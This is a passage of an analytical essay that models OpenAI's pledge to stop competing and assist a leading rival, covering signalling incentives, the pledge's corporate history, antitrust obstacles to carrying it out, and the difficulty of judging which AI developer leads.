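A binding pledge can show that a company's α is high, because it lowers the company's expected payoff less if the company values its rival's success. Suppose one company has an α of 0.5, another has an α of zero, and a rival can tell them apart only by whether they pledge. In the two-stage contest, a binding pledge lowers the first company's expected payoff by 0.6. The second company would lose 7.7 by copying the pledge.

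Suppose being thought public-spirited brings benefits outside the race, such as easier recruitment or friendlier regulators. If these benefits are worth between 0.6 and 7.7, only the company with the high α pledges, so everyone can tell which company that is. If they are worth more than 7.7, the other company pledges too. A larger reward for seeming public-spirited can therefore make a pledge less informative.

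A pledge that A can break without penalty reveals nothing about its α, since a company with an α of zero can also pledge, enjoy the benefits and keep racing after the trigger. If the penalty is small, the pledge is still a weak signal. For example, if breaking it would lose a company 3 in goodwill, one with an α of zero will still pledge whenever the benefits exceed 3. A company may also give little weight to the penalty when the trigger seems many years away, because it might never have to face it.

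### How a doubtful rival behaves

A rival that only half believes the pledge prepares for both outcomes. Suppose α is zero and everyone, including A, thinks there is an even chance that A will stop when B gets ahead. B's early effort is then 14.5, compared with 8.3 if there were no pledge and 19.8 if A were certain to stop. The most B would give up for precautions to qualify falls from 31.2 to 14.5. Doubt therefore weakens both the harmful early rush and the useful incentive to take precautions.

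After the trigger, B also has to know whether A has really stopped. If B thinks there is an even chance that A has stopped, it cuts its late effort from 22.2 to 12.5. If A is secretly still racing, it would then win half the time and gain 25, more than twice what it could expect if B assumed it was still racing. If B trusted A enough to cut its effort to 5, and A could resume racing before B reacted, A would gain 46.8.

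The same problem arises in an all-pay auction, where A loses nothing by dropping out. A is willing to stay out only because B keeps spending. If B were sure that A had left, and so spent nothing, A could win the prize with a token effort. The less B spends, the more A gains by breaking its pledge. B can slow down safely only if it can see inside A's laboratories or if A has handed over so much that it could no longer catch up.

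## What happened to OpenAI's pledge: investors, competition law and revision

OpenAI has not yet acted on its pledge to stop competing with a rival and assist it, although some critics argued in 2026 that a rival had already met the condition for doing so. Since making the pledge, OpenAI has taken money from investors who would lose out if it stopped competing, become a for-profit company and published new principles that omit the pledge. Competition law also makes the pledge harder to carry out, because regulators tend to object when close rivals stop competing.

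### Microsoft's power to block mergers

In 2019, while Microsoft was preparing to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the stop-and-assist pledge, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Amodei recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

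Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *OpenAI #16*. They write that Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and made another colleague confirm it. Altman responded that he doesn't remember this.

Tech Brew's summary of the article describes the provision as a veto over any merger the clause might lead to. But OpenAI had never promised to merge with anyone. It could have stopped its research, shared its results and encouraged its staff to join the leader without a merger, so Amodei's 80% looks too high if the provision covered only mergers. However, the deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI couldn't give a rival computing power it only rented.

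The veto also gave an investor a say in whether OpenAI stopped. In the two-stage contest, investors who care only about their returns would have to be paid more than five times as much to stop as founders with an α of 0.5.

### The approach to Anthropic

After dismissing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to replace him and raised the idea of merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) recalls in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026). The board's reasons for considering a merger had nothing to do with the pledge's trigger.

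Anthropic seems to have been interested at first. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder then on its board, later testified that Anthropic had expressed "excitement" about a merger, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He also recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, after which the idea went no further. Altman was leading OpenAI again within days.

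Even if Amodei had accepted, Microsoft might have made the merger worthless. Semafor points out that Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board but defeated Altman's removal by threatening to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Employees can make a company's pledge more credible if they would resign over a breach. In 2023, however, OpenAI's employees used the threat of resignation to bring back their chief executive, against a board that was willing to consider a merger.

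The proposal also differed from the Charter in that the leading company would have joined a smaller rival. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic at the time, but Anthropic's head would have run both companies.

### What OpenAI now says it will do

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI listed the pledge among three arrangements meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The second was a cap on shareholders' returns, which limited what they could lose if the company stopped. The third was control by a non-profit that could override commercial interests and even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders.

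OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but has only a 26% stake, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The new wording closely follows the Charter's existing mission statement, so the change is only weak evidence that OpenAI has turned against the pledge.

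*Our principles*, which Altman published on 26 April 2026, is stronger evidence. Altman left out the pledge and wrote that he expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that serious problems were solved "before proceeding further with our work". This describes a shared pause, after which OpenAI carries on. The pause could happen whoever was ahead, and the leader would get no special reward. In the staged contests, replacing the pledge with such a policy would remove B's reason to rush towards the trigger, but also its reason to take precautions to qualify for help.

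Altman promised in the same essay to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but he didn't explain why he had left out the pledge. The pledge was still on the OpenAI Charter page on 24 June 2026, so OpenAI hadn't formally withdrawn it. A rival that read both documents would have had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep the pledge, and so less reason to take precautions to qualify for it.

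OpenAI has also become more openly worried about concentrated power. In *Introducing AI Futures*, published later in 2026, it wrote that "no one company or oligopoly should determine or control the economy". A company with this view would find it awkward to commit its staff and research to helping whichever rival was ahead.

In October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals for how the industry might develop AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and another was a merger of the main AI laboratories, or at least of their most advanced research. In the third, one company would get so far ahead that it could cut off everyone else's computing power. Altman preferred the inspectorate and called the third option terrible. According to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), which relayed the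 report on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he also said OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate.

This doesn't strictly contradict the pledge, which requires OpenAI to stop only once a suitable rival is ahead. But a company that thinks it must not fall behind will probably find it hard to stop when a rival pulls ahead.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's latest position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, but proposed that all leading laboratories accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

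They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title, the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

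These limits would require a developer to stop because of what its own system could do, regardless of who was ahead. OpenAI had promised in the Charter to accept being left behind, but it now argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious laboratories wouldn't be. It said its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models, had come "at a real competitive cost".

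Other developers have also focused on collective measures. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that would help outside evaluators examine the companies' safety practices. The three companies still disagree about whether the body should test models itself.

### Who could enforce the pledge

A rival would struggle to enforce the pledge in court. OpenAI made it to nobody in particular, received nothing in return and left the terms to later agreements, so the pledge lacks most of the usual elements of a contract. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because somebody reasonably relied on it. A rival that had paid for expensive precautions to qualify for OpenAI's help might try this argument, but it would be harder to make the more vaguely the pledge was worded.

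The Foundation's board has the most direct power, because it controls the company and could presumably tell it to stop. But nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. Those nine would have to decide, on behalf of the charity, whether the company they also direct should give up the race. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline for appointing another independent director.

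The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have some power, since OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. It thinks the most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security.

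This rule could protect directors who wanted to keep the pledge. If shareholders complained that the directors had thrown away a valuable business, the directors could reply that the mission came first, and that OpenAI had said in its Charter that it would count helping others achieve the mission as success. But the rule doesn't clearly oblige directors to stop competing. They might sincerely believe that the mission required OpenAI to win, and an attorney general would find it hard to prove that they had been thinking about money. They could also argue that leaving the race was a commercial decision, which the rule doesn't cover.

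Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its social purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Apart from the Foundation, those who can sue are therefore mostly investors who would lose money if OpenAI stopped. Unless some other agreement prevents it, OpenAI can also delete the clause before a rival meets the trigger.

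### When a promise becomes an agreement

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, as when competitors reveal their plans to one another and adjust their behaviour in response. The rule also applies to American companies if their conduct affects competition in the EU.

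Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, considered whether Article 101 applies to OpenAI's pledge. They concluded that it doesn't cover a truly unilateral pledge, because a company that decides alone hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. If several developers made matching announcements, however, regulators might treat these as an agreement.

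In 2016, the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines that had been publicly announcing planned price increases. The Commission was concerned that the announcements let the companies signal their intentions to one another. Two AI developers that each publicly promised to stop if the other took the lead could raise a similar concern, though they would have a better justification.

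American law makes a comparable distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to establish any of these.

Unfortunately, most ways to improve a pledge involve an agreement. Two competitors would have to agree to pledge together, and they would have to negotiate any payment from the leader or any penalty the pledger would owe the leader for returning to the race.

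Paying for a pledge is especially risky. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company may break antitrust law by paying a potential competitor to stay out of its market, even as part of a patent settlement. An AI company that paid a rival to give up AGI research would at least draw comparisons to that case. A pledger therefore faces the least legal risk when its promise is unpaid, one-sided and easy to break, but B also has the least reason to believe such a promise.

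Even a one-sided pledge becomes an agreement once the leader accepts help. OpenAI can decide by itself to close a laboratory, but its "case-by-case agreements" on assistance would presumably count as agreements under competition law. The law may therefore permit the pledger to stop but not to assist, which can defeat the purpose of the pledge. In the earlier example with a careless outsider, A did better by racing than by stopping without helping, so it would keep racing if lawyers ruled out the help.

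### Why late cooperation is the riskiest

Hua and Belfield find that cooperation carries the greatest legal risk when it happens late in development and between close competitors. Early research is a long way from producing anything to sell, and many other groups may be doing similar work. Later, fewer competitors remain, and they may already be competing for customers. A stop-and-assist pledge involves this riskier kind of cooperation, because it takes effect only near the end of development and matters most when the pledger is close behind the leader.

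American merger rules can illustrate the paradox when the assistance takes the form of a merger. Regulators measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' market shares. Under 2023 guidelines, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept in force in February 2025, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises this sum by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, though the merging companies can try to prove otherwise.

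The table simplifies by treating each competitor's chance of winning as its market share. The last column shows how much total effort falls when one competitor leaves an ordinary Tullock contest with a prize of 100.

| Equal competitors before the merger | Index before | Index after | Presumed harmful? | Total effort saved by one exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | No | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,800 | Yes | 5 |
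| 3 | 3,333 | 5,556 | Yes | 16.7 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Yes | 50 |

A merger between two of ten competitors would not trigger the presumption against it, but one company's exit would hardly change the race. If the two were the only competitors, the exit would end the race, but the merger would create a monopoly. Regulators would object most strongly in the situation for which OpenAI made its promise, because they regard the rivalry that OpenAI wanted to end as a benefit to consumers.

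An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful in the EU if it passes four tests. It must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, and contain no unnecessary restrictions. It also must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. A pledger could make a reasonable case on the first three tests if its help prevented a disaster. It would have trouble with the fourth if its exit left the rival it assisted without a serious competitor, however large the gain in safety.

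If a third competitor remained, the agreement would be more likely to pass. But it would also do less good, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a third team close behind removes most of the safety benefit of A's exit.

The EU automatically exempts some joint research from Article 101, under a regulation that came into force in July 2023 and runs until June 2035. Competitors qualify only if together they hold no more than 25% of the market for products the research could improve or replace. Two of the largest AI developers could easily exceed that, depending on how regulators defined the market.

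Other conditions also fit the pledge badly:

- All parties must have full access to the final results for further research and for commercial use. A one-way gift of research help to B would therefore not qualify unless A could use what came out of it.
- The parties may agree not to do the same research separately while the joint project lasts, but not after it ends. A could suspend its own AGI research to work with B, but it couldn't promise to stay out for good.
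- Most limits on output or sales remove the exemption. A promise by A to withdraw its existing products would probably do so.

Losing the exemption doesn't make an agreement illegal, but the companies then have to judge for themselves whether it restricts competition and, if so, whether it passes the four tests. Those questions are difficult to settle when a rival may be less than two years from AGI.

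### The American dispute over slowing down

Guidance in the United States is less settled. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to joint research. It requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits and harms instead of condemning it automatically, and companies that notify the government of their venture face ordinary rather than triple damages. But the law was written for companies that want to do research together, so it is less obviously useful to one that promises to stop.

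The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. He suggested a standards body or antitrust waivers. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that some lawyers agreed a coordinated pause could be an illegal "output restriction". Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already introduced a bill in July to exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law.

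OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, didn't expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive information for safety reasons. Companies can also share information about cyberattacks under guidance from the Obama administration. These precedents would help a pledger warn the leader about a dangerous fault, but they don't cover a promise to leave the market.

The proposed exemption made many people suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, which together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging" (Law360,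 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

A stop-and-assist pledge is less open to this suspicion in one respect, because the pledger gives up its own position. But the leader would have one fewer competitor and the pledger's help, and smaller companies might not care that the arrangement began as generosity.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies agreed to limit how quickly their models improve, so customers are paying for products that will improve more slowly. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, Hetzscholdt (2026) notes that the complaint concerns collective restraint, since each company remains free to delay its own models. No court has yet decided whether there was any agreement.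 If the theory succeeds, it would naturally apply to a deal in which one developer stopped and another promised to go slowly.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed action.

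One of the experts raised a more basic objection, that under antitrust law courts can weigh harm to competition against benefits to competition, but perhaps not against other benefits, such as safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. A pledger that defended its exit by saying competition itself was dangerous would be making a very similar argument. It might do better to argue that its help gave customers a better product, since a safer AI system is presumably worth more to them.

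A pledger could reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter in advance. But the department reviews specific proposals, so it may not be willing to assess a deal with an unnamed rival on unwritten terms. With a two-year trigger, as in OpenAI's example, the company would have some time to get an answer after a leader emerged. It would have more to show the department if it had already drafted a standard agreement setting out who could see what, which research would stop and for how long.

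### Helping only with safety

Hua and Belfield suggest that a pledger could redirect its work to safety instead of adding its staff and computing power to the leader's main research. This arrangement is easier to defend because the companies can point to a specific benefit and share only what they need to achieve it. It also matches OpenAI's 2023 description of the clause, which mentioned helping others "to advance safety". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute over waivers suggests.

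AI companies have considered such cooperation while continuing to race. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies had come close to agreeing to test each other's systems. A pledger could start with this kind of work long before the trigger, while there were still several strong competitors and less legal risk. The two sides would also learn how to work together before they had to do so quickly.

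But the legally safest kind of help isn't always the most useful. Safety work doesn't hold back a careless third competitor unless it also lets B move faster. It can also encourage B to take its technology further, so A might want B to agree on a stopping point in return for the help. That agreement would limit how capable B's product could become, and the subscribers in California say the AI companies have no right to agree on such limits. If a government set the limit instead, B would have to obey it without any agreement with A, and A could offer its help separately.

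## Disputes over who leads and whether the trigger has been reached

Even if the law allows a pledger to stop, somebody has to decide whether the trigger has been reached. OpenAI's wording requires three judgements: how near the rival is to AGI, whether it is nearer than OpenAI, and whether it is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".

### What somebody has to judge

B knows the most about how close it is to AGI. It can see its unreleased models, training plans and failed experiments, while A sees only what B sells and publishes and what it hears from staff who have changed employers. If B wants A out of the race, B benefits from appearing close to AGI, and A benefits from saying AGI is far off. But A may also be telling investors that AGI is near, which undermines its case against B if B is at least as capable.

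Judging who leads requires evidence from both companies, and neither has all of it, so even an honest pledger can get it wrong. Suppose companies A and B each keep a new model internal for three months before releasing it. If A compares its own internal models with B's released ones, it will underestimate B's progress by three months. A can correct for this, but it has to guess how long B waits.

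The difference between the two developers' chances may also be small. Suppose B has a 50% chance of building AGI within two years, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, and A's programme is identical to B's but three months behind. A's chance is then 45%, so a forecaster would have to tell 45% from 50%.

Whether B qualifies depends on its test results, its accident record and how it behaved when precautions were burdensome. B also holds most of this evidence and will want to present it favorably. A gains by finding fault, because its promise doesn't bind it if B fails to qualify. Events will eventually show how near B was to the goal, but people who agree on every fact about B may still disagree about whether its values are right.

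A stops only if it judges that B meets all three conditions, so modest doubts about each one add up. If B does meet them and A has an independent 80% chance of recognising each, A stops only 51% of the time. If A judges B more harshly, so that each chance falls to 60%, it stops 22% of the time, even though no single judgement looks outrageous.

### A lead measured with error

Suppose A has promised to stop if it estimates B's lead at three months or more. A's estimates are normally distributed around the true lead with a standard deviation of three months, so about two thirds of them fall within three months of the truth. If A overrates itself, it also unknowingly subtracts three months from each estimate of B's lead.

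| B's true lead | Chance that an honest A stops | Chance that a self-flattering A stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 16% |
| 6 months | 84% | 50% |
| 9 months | 98% | 84% |

The top row shows the opposite mistake, in which an honest A gives up an even race. Raising the threshold to six months would reduce this to 2% of the time, but A would then stop only half the time when B really was six months ahead.

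Better measurement reduces both errors if A is honest. If the standard deviation fell to a month and a half, an honest A with the original threshold would stop 98% of the time when B was six months ahead and 2% of the time when they were level. A self-flattering A would still stop only half the time when B was six months ahead. If B was three months ahead, A's chance of stopping would fall from 16% to 2%, because random errors would less often offset its bias.

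How often A checks also matters. If A made a fresh estimate every month, with independent errors, and stopped the first time an estimate put its rival three months ahead, it would have a 65% chance of quitting an even race within half a year. A pledge should therefore depend on an average of several estimates or on a lead that lasts.

B will take A's likely errors into account. In the two-stage example, if A stops with probability q when B wins the early stage, B's early stake is

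q·100 + (1 − q)·44.4 − 11.1

| Chance that A stops (q) | B's early stake | B's early effort | Most B would give up to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.9 | 19.8 | 31.2 |
| 84% | 80.0 | 18.1 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 61.1 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 16% | 42.2 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| 0% (no pledge) | 33.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

These figures assume that both sides know q and that A never stops by mistake when it is ahead. If winning the early stage puts B six months ahead, A's tendency to overrate its own position lowers q from 84% to 50%. B then acts as if it distrusted A's promise, even though A intends to keep it.

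### When both sides pledge

Two pledgers can each honestly believe that the other should stop. If they are level and their errors in judging who leads are independent, there is a 25% chance that both think they lead and a 25% chance that both think they trail. If each also overestimates its own position by three months, those chances become 71% and 3%.

When both competitors think they lead, neither stops, and each may accuse the other of breaking its pledge. This can be worse than having no pledges. In the two-stage example, competitors who expect the loser of the early stage to quit each put in 25 units of effort to win it. If both then believe they have won, each puts in another 22.2 in the late stage. Total effort is then 94.4, compared with 61.1 if neither had pledged.

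If both companies think they are far enough behind to stop, each offers its help to a rival that has also stopped. With no third competitor, this amounts to a pause, which might suit people worried about haste. But the pause would be fragile, since the first company to realise its mistake could resume and win with little effort. If there is a third competitor, it takes the lead, whether or not it is careful.

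The two companies could avoid such mistakes by comparing estimates before either acted. But that would involve telling each other about their plans, and regulators worry about that kind of contact between competitors.

### Competitors who overrate themselves

The assumption that A overestimates itself has some support from competitions where players get prompt feedback. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to predict how they would do against the other entrants. The poker players' forecasts were random guesses with an optimistic bias. The chess players, who knew more about their opponents' ability, made informed guesses but still overestimated themselves. Better public information about AI companies might therefore make their self-assessments more accurate without removing the bias.

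Telling a company about the bias may not help much either. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) cites a survey in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were probably overconfident but didn't see themselves that way. The evidence is mixed, though, as the paper also cites a laboratory experiment in which most people thought others were unbiased.

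In their own model, each competitor believes its effort counts λ times as much as it really does. With n equal competitors and a prize of 100, each one spends

100·λ(n − 1) / (λ + n − 1)²

If there are two competitors and λ is 2, each spends 22.2 instead of 25 because it thinks it is comfortably ahead. If there are five, each spends 22.2 instead of 16 because, although it still thinks it is unlikely to win, it overestimates what more effort would achieve. Together the five spend 111, more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence also draws more competitors into the contest. It is therefore more dangerous in a crowded AI race than in a race between two companies.

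The result depends on what competitors are wrong about. Bansah, Neilson and Lee (2024) model a player who directly overestimates its chance of winning, and find that it tries harder than an unbiased opponent and does better. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris object that if overconfidence is defined this way, a very confident player's perceived chances may not be valid probabilities.

With only two competitors, overrating one's own position probably matters more for the trigger than for effort. Suppose A is behind in the late stage, so that B's effort counts double, but A thinks they are level, and B knows that A thinks so. A's effort is then 25 instead of 22.2, and B's is 22.9. The contest hardly changes, but A won't stop because it believes the two are level.

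### Boasting and hiding

Companies without a pledge already have reasons to advertise their progress. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) considers a leader that has an interim result and a follower that doesn't yet. The leader can publish its result to show that it is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit, but the follower can also learn from it.

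Give each interim result a score from 0 to 1. The final product's value falls at random between that score and 1, finishing costs 0.4, and if both firms finish, competition leaves each with 60% of its product's value. A follower that expects to be alone always continues. If it is sure that the leader will continue, it needs a score of at least a third, because

0.6 × (1 + score)/2 ≥ 0.4

Now suppose publication lets the follower close half the gap between its score and the leader's. If the leader publishes a score of 0.4, a follower with a score below 0.27 quits. If the leader publishes 0.8, even the weakest follower rises to 0.4 and stays. Gill finds that a leader may therefore publish fairly good results and keep the best secret. In the published version, Gill (2008) adds that when development is cheap, the leader can deter its rival just as well without disclosing anything.

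In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), firms are unsure about each other and about whether the project is feasible, and a firm announces a first-stage success only if the success comes early enough in the race.

Once A has promised to quit, B needs only to convince it that the trigger has been reached, so B has a reason to exaggerate its lead. Suppose B is three months ahead but can make its lead look like six. The chance that an honest A stops then rises from 50% to 84%. A's exit is worth 55.6 to B at that point, so the exaggeration is worth about 19. A also has a reason to exaggerate its progress. If it is six months behind and can make the gap look like three, its chance of having to stop falls by 34 percentage points, but this is worth only 3.8 to an A with α at zero.

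A will expect B to exaggerate and will discount its claims, so B has to offer evidence that A can check, and A may learn something from that evidence. If A then stops, B loses nothing, so a reliable pledge makes openness less risky for B and can lead it to reveal the results that Gill's leader would hide. But if A decides from the evidence that B is only two months ahead, B has helped a competitor that is still racing.

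B may prefer to keep quiet about its lead until the lead reaches the trigger. Under the three-month rule, revealing a two-month lead does not trigger A's pledge, and it gives A a reason to hurry. B might therefore say little for a long time and then suddenly reveal a large lead, leaving A little time to prepare its help.

Secrecy can also keep a trailing competitor in the race. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) studies a contest between a leader that needs one more breakthrough and a chaser that needs two. The chaser stays in at least as long when the organiser hides the chaser's first breakthrough as when the organiser announces it.

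If both companies have pledged, each has an incentive to claim the lead first. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies a similar situation, in which two firms secretly improve an invention and each decides when to patent its version. As time passes, each firm becomes more afraid that the other is about to file, and so more willing to file a weaker version. They usually file even sooner if they can see each other's progress, because each firm's readiness to file early makes the other more afraid of being beaten. Likewise, two pledgers who could see each other's progress might claim the lead when barely ahead, unless the trigger required a substantial lead.

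### When knowing who leads adds to the danger

The pledge works only if A learns that it is behind, but that knowledge can affect how carefully both sides behave. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small performance advantage raises a competitor's chance of winning. An advantage of 0.25 gives a 73% chance of winning when decisiveness is 4 and a 92% chance when it is 10.

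As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each side can give up precautions, measured from 0 to 1, for performance. If two rivals know they are level and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, their equilibrium precaution is 2 divided by the decisiveness, or 0.5 at a decisiveness of 4 and only 0.2 at 10.

In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, public information about capabilities stops being safer than private information once decisiveness exceeds about 6. When no side knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, the race is always at least as safe as when each side knows only its own.

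Races may become more decisive as the remaining steps become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long its bombs would take to build, and secrecy and haste had increased. This pattern is awkward for OpenAI's pledge because people can best judge whether a project has an even chance of success within two years when the path is clear, which is also when close rivals are most tempted to cut corners.

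Boasts can backfire too. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States, whose air force already believed it was far behind, responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. B would be wise to boast only to a pledger it expects to keep its promise to stop, because the same boast could make a rival that has promised nothing race harder.

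A laggard that wrongly thinks it leads may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that both sides take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. Precautions can fall by 45% if both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities.

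### The claim that OpenAI's trigger had been reached

A March 2026 blog post argued that OpenAI was already obliged to stop. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the post argued that Altman's AGI forecasts had shortened to roughly two years and that OpenAI's main models ranked behind those of Anthropic and Google, which together met OpenAI's own example of a trigger. The post was partly a comment on how founding ideals give way to commercial incentives.

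Altman's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. If he meant that the odds are even at two years, the chance of AGI arriving within that time is exactly one half, no better. If he meant that the average wait is two years, and AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance is 63%. Either way, the forecast doesn't give the chance that a particular rival will build it. The author used the rankings to fill this gap, assuming that whoever has the better product is nearer to AGI.

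Anthropic and Google were both ahead, but OpenAI had promised to help "this project", and helping one would have meant working against the other. OpenAI could also have replied that it had never accepted either company as value-aligned, or that the two-year figure was only an example.

OpenAI can give these replies because it worded the clause loosely, so they don't show that the author was wrong about the clause's spirit. A company that has made such a pledge should at least be able to explain why the trigger hasn't been reached if its chief executive expects AGI within about two years and its products trail a rival's. But the author's evidence was too indirect to show that the trigger had been reached.

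A pledge gives a company a reason to avoid optimistic forecasts. Predicting that the technology will arrive soon may help the company raise money, but critics can then quote the prediction as proof that the trigger is near. The company can avoid this problem by predicting that it will be first, which gives it one more reason to overstate its position.

### How often first place changes

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic was back in first place with a different model and OpenAI had moved up to second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2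 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Other rankings disagree. Arena, a website where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, had two Google models in a statistical tie for first place in the week of 9 November. None of OpenAI's models was in its top eight, going by the scores in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The report warned that Arena measures what users like, not absolute ability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and biology, although it did badly at software engineering.

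| Date in 2026 | Ranking | First place | OpenAI's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Intelligence Index | Anthropic | One point behind |
| 28 October | Intelligence Index | Google | Two points behind |
| 9–15 November | Arena | Google | Outside the top eight |
| 17 November | Intelligence Index | Anthropic | Second |
| 26 November | GDPx | OpenAI | First |

If OpenAI had used these rankings to decide when to stop, it would have had to help Anthropic on one day and Google on the next. A month later, it could have claimed that nobody was ahead of it.

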